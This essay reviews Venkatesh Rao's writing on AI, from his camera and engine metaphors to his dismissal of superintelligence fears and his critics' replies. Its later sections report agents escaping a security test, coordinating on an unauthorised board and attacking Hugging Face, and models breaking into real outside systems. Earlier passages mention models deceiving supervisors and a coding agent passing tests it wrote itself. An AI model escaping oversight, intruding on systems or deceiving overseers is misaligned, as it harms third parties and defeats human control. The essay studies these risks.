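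Rao's imagined story machine of 2032 works as an example of a camera. When a man asks for a fantasy story, the AI first shows him dragons, knights and magic potions and watches his face. It drops what bores him, tries out fragments of dialogue, then shows him trailers for several possible stories and watches again before writing one. Each of these actions is small, takes little effort and gives the system more information about his taste.

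An example of an engine is a coding agent that works inside a company, far from any customer. It writes a program, runs tests that it also wrote, passes them and moves on to the next program. Its predictions keep coming true because nothing outside the loop can contradict them. Output and the computing bill both rise sharply, but nobody needed the programs. Rao says many organisations are finding that this kind of "productivity" does nothing for their profits.

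This is sensible advice about feedback, but it changes the thesis. In 2023 Rao called AI a camera however people used it. In 2026 he says the same model can be a camera or an engine depending on the job and the feedback, so the "not" in the title has become a recommendation rather than a description. Rao also gives no common scale for comparing how much an agent sees with how much it does. He quotes Sreeram Kannan, founder of Eigenlabs, who defines intelligence as a unit of information driving a unit of energy, but Rao doesn't say how to measure either in an actual agent.

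Rao has kept trying other metaphors for AI. *Our Eukaryotic Moment* (Rao, 2026) compares the arrival of AI to the origin of complex cells, with AI as the nucleus and humans as the mitochondria, the former bacteria that supply the cell with energy. He offers this as an alternative to the "synthetic mind" of mid-century science fiction, on the grounds that AI grew out of books, forums, jokes and fan fiction. A month later, he wrote in an essay's subtitle that the brain is already a bicycle and "AI is a motorcycle". These are separate attempts to move away from the image of AI as a robot mind, and they don't form a single theory.

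### Proofs that no human had written

In the camera essay, Rao also suggested that models are perhaps "exactly as smart as their training data conceivably could be", or very nearly. Part of his evidence was a Twitter thread whose author attributed the differences among the best models to their data.

In 2021, Rao had argued almost the reverse. He expected AIs to "rapidly outgrow" human experience by making their own data, as AlphaGo Zero had.

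The mathematics of late 2026 supports Rao's earlier view. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem by its model Claude, which *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026) described. Operators are rules for moving the points of a space around, and the problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed part of that space, other than the zero point alone, into itself. Claude built an operator that doesn't. Neither proof was in anything a human had written, so models can go beyond what is explicit in their data.

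A defender of the camera metaphor could reply that these proofs were already in latent space, the internal map on which a trained model places similar things near each other. The proofs do follow from definitions and techniques in the training data, but every theorem follows from its axioms in the same way, including those nobody will ever find. If "latent in the data" covers everything that follows from the data, then the ceiling on what models can do in mathematics rules out no theorem.

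The camera view can be tested if Rao commits to a stricter version, in which performance stops at the same level if the training data stays fixed and only the processing changes. This version seems to be wrong, because models do better on hard problems when users let them reason for longer, with no new training data. Rao might compare this to a longer exposure, but a longer exposure lets in more light from the scene, while a model that reasons for longer about the same question need not take in anything new. The improvement comes from the processing, which he had treated as minor.

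Training raises the same difficulty. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of problems in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check each proof. Rao could count those attempts as data. But then processing would create data, and anyone could raise the ceiling by buying more computing power.

A month before the local smoothing proof, Rao (2026) offered a better explanation of AI mathematics in *The Curiously Playable Universe*. He argues that when AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it was playing on "game boards" that mathematicians had spent a century building. Lean gives a program a clear position, a set of legal moves and a reliable check on whether a proof is correct. This explanation emphasizes feedback rather than the data, which had been the emphasis of the camera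 essay.

It fits the new results only partly. Mathematicians already understood the area well, having worked out that local smoothing would imply other major conjectures. But OpenAI's proof dates from 18 October and its Lean version from the next day, so it seems the models found the proof without Lean, which was used to check it afterwards.

Rao's rule for agents also doesn't settle whether a theorem-proving AI is a camera or an engine. He associates engines with highly playable domains, and formal mathematics is about as playable as a domain can be. Yet a proof is a gain in information with almost no side effects, which is how he describes the output of a camera. *Brute intelligence*, an essay about a counterexample found with AI, fits the engine description better, since its author thinks counterexamples suit a machine that can "theorize, test, theorize, test, over and over". It also reports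 the mathematician Terence Tao's view that brute force alone could not have found that counterexample.

Rao also distinguishes producing theorems from finding the structure they share. Suppose an AI generates a million correct theorems that interest nobody, and a second AI notices that 800,000 of them are cases of one unnamed structure. Rao thinks the second has done more mathematics. This seems right, and it is better to ask whether the new proofs reveal such a structure than whether they were latent in the data. Rao acknowledges that this distinction doesn't guarantee humans a lasting role, because an AI may turn out to be good at finding the structures too.

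### Friendly readers

The idea of artificial time quickly found admirers. Rao (2021) wrote in *Superhistory Redux* that the Strelka Institute had invited him to lecture on it that summer. The productivity writer Tiago Forte restated the argument on his company's site, Forte Labs, where he called artificial time the most profound invention of the age and presented his own note-taking method, the "Second Brain", as a way to draw on it. Forte repeated the figure of 200 years for Carlsen but left out Rao's admission that he had invented it. Forte was already friendly to Rao's work, since Rao's blog, Ribbonfarm, lists him as a guest contributor.

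The homage with the germ theory comment, by a writer who signs as BackTheBunny, raises Carlsen's age to 250. BackTheBunny also took a personal lesson from Rao, about what the homage calls the "terminal loop". The lesson is that a 75-year-old who has repeated much the same routine for forty years isn't much older than 35 in data terms. BackTheBunny now judges other people's experience this way, while granting that there is more to life than collecting data.

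"Text is All You Need" drew a smaller response. Bownds (2023) posted passages from it on his blog, as he had done with the first mediocre computing essay. The pseudonymous *The AI Is You* made the argument more mystical, treating AI as analogous to humanity and adding that "we are an abstraction of it". None of these admirers speaks for the post-rationalists or TPOT, and they are too few to show what that scene thinks of Rao's account.

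Sheffield's podcast interview with Rao, *Why mediocrity seems to be the key to innovation*, is the most searching of the friendly exchanges. Sheffield introduced AI as "neither a magical god-being nor a tremendous scam", and Rao agreed that it is a normal technology, though a profound one. In the interview, he preferred to call AI a mirror, the best yet for people who want to see their own minds. This is hard to reconcile with his camera metaphor, which he had praised for turning attention away from humans.

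When Sheffield said that AI was no help with current events or with understanding reality, Rao replied that it had already improved a great deal at both, and that people should add "yet" to anything they think AI can't do. He complained of critics who start from a pet theory of what AI is and derive "pseudo theorems" about what it can never do. The data ceiling he had proposed himself would also have been a pseudo theorem if he had held to it.

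## Why does Rao call fear of superintelligence meaningless, and what do critics answer?

Rao made his main argument about AI risk in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, a 2022 essay that predates ChatGPT. He wrote it before he began the mediocre computing series and later filed it under that heading. In it, he compared special fears of AI to fear of ghosts or hell. He called them nonsense in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, meaning that a sentence can be easy to read and still mean nothing, like "water is triangular".

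By "hyperanthropomorphism" Rao means crediting AI with "super" versions of traits that people define badly even in themselves, such as consciousness, intention and general intelligence. His argument against it has six premises:

1. AI carries ordinary engineering risks. It can misread X-rays, a faulty update can disable a fleet of cars, and a trading program can lose billions. Engineers have ordinary ways of managing such risks.
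2. Special fears of AI go beyond these risks and rest on ill-defined traits turned up to "super".
3. A "super" trait needs an owner, and there must be something it is like to be that owner.
4. There is something it is like to be an entity only if its experience is "worldlike", meaning that it experiences a coherent world and can tell itself apart from it.
5. Situatedness and embodiment can supply such experience. A situated AI has a location and a boundary between itself and everything else. An embodied AI consists of matter that it cares about and may try to protect or enlarge.
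6. Language models have neither, and the internet text they learn from doesn't supply worldlike experience in some other way.

Rao concludes that a superintelligent language model makes no more sense than Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the colour blue.

The phrase in the third premise comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like for a bat to be a bat, rather than what it would be like for a person to hang upside down in a cave. Rao shortens the phrase to "SIILTBness".

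Rao supports the sixth premise by comparing a model with a baby. A baby's first impressions are a blur, but they come from a real world, where it can touch near things and see distant things shift as it moves. This structure helps the baby separate itself from its surroundings. Rao thinks the contents of the internet are a junk heap by comparison and aren't about anything in the way a baby's impressions are. One LessWrong reader objected that the internet also carries signals from webcams, seismographs and satellites, so a model connected to it could observe more of the physical world than any person can.

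Rao aimed the argument at fears of superintelligence, but it applies equally to hopes for it. If "superintelligence" has no meaning, nobody can sensibly promise that a kind superintelligence will end disease and poverty. The argument doesn't rule out specific predictions, good or bad, such as a useful new drug or a disastrous software update.

### A salamander and a bus timetable

To give his opponents the best possible case, Rao grants that computation might produce experience, although he doubts it. He imagines engineers replacing a living salamander's neurons, one at a time, with silicon circuits that do the same work, until the animal is a robot. They also build a second robot from scratch to the same design. The procedure might slowly kill the salamander, so that neither robot feels anything, or the converted robot might feel something while its twin, which behaves in much the same way,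 does not. Rao finds no outcome obviously right, and accepts that there might be something it is like to be a computer.

He chose a salamander because nobody considers it superintelligent. If a salamander has experience, then experience doesn't depend on great intelligence, and adding computing power to a system is no evidence that the system has experience.

But the thought experiment also works against him. Suppose only one of the two robots has experience. Both still hunt in much the same way, so a fly has as much reason to avoid one as the other. Rao needs to explain why whether an AI has experience should matter to anyone it might harm, since his salamander example suggests that it doesn't.

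Some people took AlphaGo Zero's skill at looking many moves ahead as evidence that superintelligence is a coherent idea. Rao answers that a printed bus timetable "thinks" a thousand moves ahead, and is "smarter" than you if you can't memorise it. He is right that one number, such as moves ahead or parameters, can grow without limit without indicating general intelligence. But a LessWrong reader pointed out that the timetable is wrong once roadworks divert the bus, and can't correct itself. People who fear AI have in mind a system that would find another route.

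### Does danger require experience?

Several LessWrong readers thought Rao had answered the wrong question. The user ukc10014, who wrote the longest reply, *Responding to Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, asked what a language model could do even if it had no inner life. Suppose a model whose owner has given it a credit card reads that a worker has died. It might send flowers to the family, or it might order a mausoleum modelled on the ancient one at Halicarnassus. People can worry about that expense without knowing whether there is something it is like to be the model.

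The reply also summarises two scenarios from 2022 that don't rely on consciousness. Ajeya Cotra imagined developers training one model on many kinds of task, from writing software to forecasting, and rewarding it when people approve of the results. Such a model would benefit from understanding its trainers, including what they fail to notice. Richard Ngo described how a model might learn goals that correlate with reward during training, and later pursue them on a larger scale. The evidence at the time was slight, such as a program in a toy environment that had tried to deceive its human supervisor. ukc10014 admits that the predicted failures existed only in early form, and sympathises somewhat with outsiders who couldn't see a catastrophe in them.

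In a separate discussion among effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, one reader offered evolution as a counterexample. Evolution has no mind, yet it keeps producing viruses that disrupt human societies. A computer search through enough designs could be dangerous in the same way. The reader also defined intelligence without reference to people, as the ability to find a good answer while checking few possibilities. This definition partly answers Rao's complaint about undefined traits, but it leaves open whether a system that searches efficiently in one field will do so in every other, as "general" intelligence would require.

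The dispute depends on the third premise. If an AI can be dangerously capable without experience, the special fears could still make sense even if everything Rao says about bodies and internet text is true. His critics have the stronger argument here. Rao shows that people use words like "sentience" loosely, and ukc10014 grants that this may be a fair criticism of the mass media, but a careful argument about risk doesn't need those words.

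Rao suggests in the same essay that a system without worldlike experience would act like someone who is hallucinating. It might be unpredictable and even dangerous, but it would be less capable than a human. This is a better version of the premise because it is a claim about competence that events could prove wrong.

Rao makes even this version harder to defend by conceding that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, which never had a physical body. If a Go board offers enough of a world, a computer system might too, at least for an agent that acts in it and observes the results.

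### Sharks, viruses and copies

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whose response ukc10014 cites, focused on the end of Rao's essay, where Rao describes how somebody might build an AI that deserved special fear. They would give it a body, or make its training worldlike in some other way, let it develop a sense of self, and then increase its abilities. Rao thinks this is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real. Byrnes saw a familiar bad argument here, in which someone dismisses the danger because current methods won't work and then describes a method that will. He argued that if AI needs a body, people can build robots.

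Byrnes asked Rao whether he thought that nobody would ever build such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it couldn't. A subscriber copied the question into the comments on the essay. Byrnes disagreed with all three positions. He thought that "never" is a very long time, that nobody had solved alignment, and that computers would eventually run something equivalent to the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann, a hundred times faster and in billions of copies.

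Rao's answer relied mainly on the third option. He agreed that "forever" is a long time, but he denied that agency, the ability to get things done in the world, grows in proportion to computing power. An AI with a hundred times a human's computing power would not be a hundred times as effective, because the hard part is dealing with reality. He guessed that the benefits of more computing power level off and that humans are already near that point, which might be why evolution has not produced anything smarter. On this view, even an AI with a body and a full experience of the world would pose an ordinary problem, and aligning it would at best resemble "aligning" with sharks or the Covid virus.

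This position is stronger than the claim about meaning because it could turn out to be true, but the evidence for it is thin. Food supply and the width of the birth canal limited how large brains could evolve to be, and data centres face neither limit. The virus is also a strange example for Rao to choose, because it killed millions of people without having any experience or intelligence.

Another commenter thought Rao had underestimated how much it matters that AI can be copied. The commenter argued that a person can't take over a government mostly because they would need many accomplices and the police would catch them first, while copies of a single AI might coordinate without recruiting anyone. The commenter's minimum scenario required only software that did what human hackers already do, but faster and on most of the world's computers, with no new technology or superhuman intelligence.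 Rao classed even this as a normal engineering risk, like reactor meltdowns and chemical leaks. The commenter replied that people survive a meltdown and change the next reactor, but nobody could simply write an incident report after most computers had stopped working. By then Rao considered the debate as futile as one between creationists and evolutionists, and was content to let history judge.

### What counts as ordinary engineering?

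Rao restated his position in June 2023, after the Titan submersible imploded. Bownds (2023), in *Managing the risks of AI in pragmatic ways*, quotes him calling AI risk "very similar to ordinary kinds of engineering risk" and dismissing "lurid theological conceptions" of it. Bownds blames the implosion on the company's head, who took design risks to save money. The comparison shows that an ordinary risk can still be deadly, and that engineers' methods protect people only if companies use them.

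*Responding to Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* questions whether Rao's examples are comparable to advanced AI. Bridges mostly fail one at a time, engineers understand thermostats well, and neither involves software that works to deceive its users. ukc10014 considers trading algorithms the closest of Rao's examples to advanced AI. Even senior managers may not understand how their firm makes trading decisions. The firms also depend on one another, and when they fail, outsiders bear much of the cost, as happened after 2008.

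Ordinary engineering also relies on being able to study a failure and improve the next design. ukc10014 thinks it at least possible that companies will deploy the first badly misaligned AI so widely that no recovery follows. Even that possibility makes trial and error alone a poor plan. Rao could reply that nuclear weapons, which are on his list of normal risks, don't allow many second chances either, but this would weaken the reassurance that the word "normal" was meant to provide.

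### Break-ins by models without bodies

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and roughly 700 eventually joined the attack. They divided up the work and agreed on rules among themselves. Rao's essay *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses*, from a part of his newsletter that he labels AI-assisted, takes these figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

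In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported four cases of its own in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

These incidents count against the idea that a system without a body can act only clumsily. Rao was right that such systems can be badly confused about the world they are in. But he expected the confusion to keep them below human competence, and these models broke into real companies while confused. The incidents don't refute his claim that agency levels off near the human level, because skilled people can break into computers too. Networks also consist largely of text and code, so lacking a body should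 handicap a language model least there.

Rao's own reading of the OpenAI case draws on two stories. In James Thurber's "The Secret Life of Walter Mitty", a mild man passes a hospital and imagines himself a heroic surgeon. Rao thinks the agents did something similar. They read a research paper about their test and inferred that the scoring program would reject a correct answer found in the wrong way. The program made no such check, but the agents organised large efforts around the belief. In Isaac Asimov's "Reason", a robot worships the energy converter of a solar power station and runs the station perfectly. Rao concludes that a system can act competently on a false picture of the world, and that its success may then hide the mistake.

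Rao finds the same habits in people who wrote about the incident. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as civilisations and compared one of them to Alexander the Great. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw the incident as confirming rationalist predictions, and Rao thinks he counted even the agents' mistakes as evidence of sophisticated reasoning. METR's investigators had so much material that they relied on other AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that these often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they studied.

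Rao also resists reading this as an ordinary security failure, although his 2022 essay would suggest that reading. He agrees with the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf that OpenAI had reduced safeguards, isolated the agents poorly and failed to watch them closely. But he thinks this may explain only how the agents escaped. He proposes fixing the security, giving a large group of agents a safe way to leave each other messages, and seeing whether they organise again. If they do, he writes, "bad security explained the escape but not the swarm".

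Rao distinguishes three kinds of autonomy. He concludes that the agents clearly made their own plans and seem to have organised themselves to a significant degree, but that nobody has shown they invented an independent final goal. This is more careful than either the alarmed or the dismissive accounts. In 2022 he wanted someone to establish that there was something it is like to be an AI before discussing its "intentions". He now judges autonomy by what the agents did and looks for experiments that would distinguish between rival explanations, which is much the same as what his critics had asked for. Asimov's robot is also a problem for his older argument, because it performs superbly without a correct idea of the world or of itself.

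The incidents still partly fit the category of ordinary engineering risk, because better isolation and monitoring are familiar remedies and the companies were able to study what had gone wrong. Rao fairly warns that if these remedies work, that won't prove that nothing new happened. We also can't learn much from recovery in these cases about ukc10014's worry, which is about a failure too large to recover from.

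### Intelligence as a hoard

By the autumn of 2026 Rao was writing less about the meaning of AI fears and more about the people who hold them. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) uses "EA formation" for the wider network of effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety institutions. He has friends in it and used to find it easy to ignore, but now considers it too powerful to ignore. He complains that its members are good at expressing doubt within a model, such as 60% confidence rather than 80%, but poor at doubting the model itself. The same criticism applies to his own odds about ghosts, where he expressed great confidence within a framework whose central premise his critics had rejected.

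A month later, Rao's *Cognitive Mercantilism* (2026) offered an economic explanation of "AI panic", drawing on Joyce Appleby's history of capitalism, *The Relentless Revolution*. In her account, the mercantilists who came before capitalism treated wealth as a fixed stock of land and gold, so one country's gain was another's loss. They also distrusted the poor and barely noticed them as customers. Rao thinks many people now treat intelligence this way. In his view, they want to hoard it and leave it to certified experts, and they expect automation to create billions of useless minds.

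Rao offers farming as a counterexample. Perhaps four-fifths of people once worked the land, and a mercantilist would have expected them to be useless anywhere else. Rao can barely keep a houseplant alive, yet he eats better than any early modern peasant. He suggests that most people could likewise consume a lot of intelligence without producing much. He also takes an example of growing demand from Appleby's history. Before the factories came, Britons went from working about 250 days a year to about 300, many by choice, to buy tea, sugar and Indian cottons.

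The analogy doesn't explain how people will pay. Farm workers who left the land could sell other kinds of work, much of it mental, but AI may compete for that work too. The growth in demand also caused harm, since enslaved people produced much of the sugar.

Thornhill (2026), in *التقدم المتواصل للرأسمالية المعرفية*, a Financial Times column in Arabic translation, reports that Rao expects AI agents to become a source of demand themselves. Thornhill finds the theory attractive but open to challenge, because AI may instead concentrate wealth and power in a few companies. He cites a Pew survey in which 40% of Americans expected AI to have a bad effect on society over the next two decades and only 16% expected a good one. But he also notes that 49% of Americans now use chatbots and new companies are using AI to grow faster and more cheaply than earlier ones did.

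Rao's economic argument is a reasonable answer to people who fear becoming useless. But it doesn't address Byrnes's question, because an AI could make everyone richer for years and still pursue goals its makers never intended.
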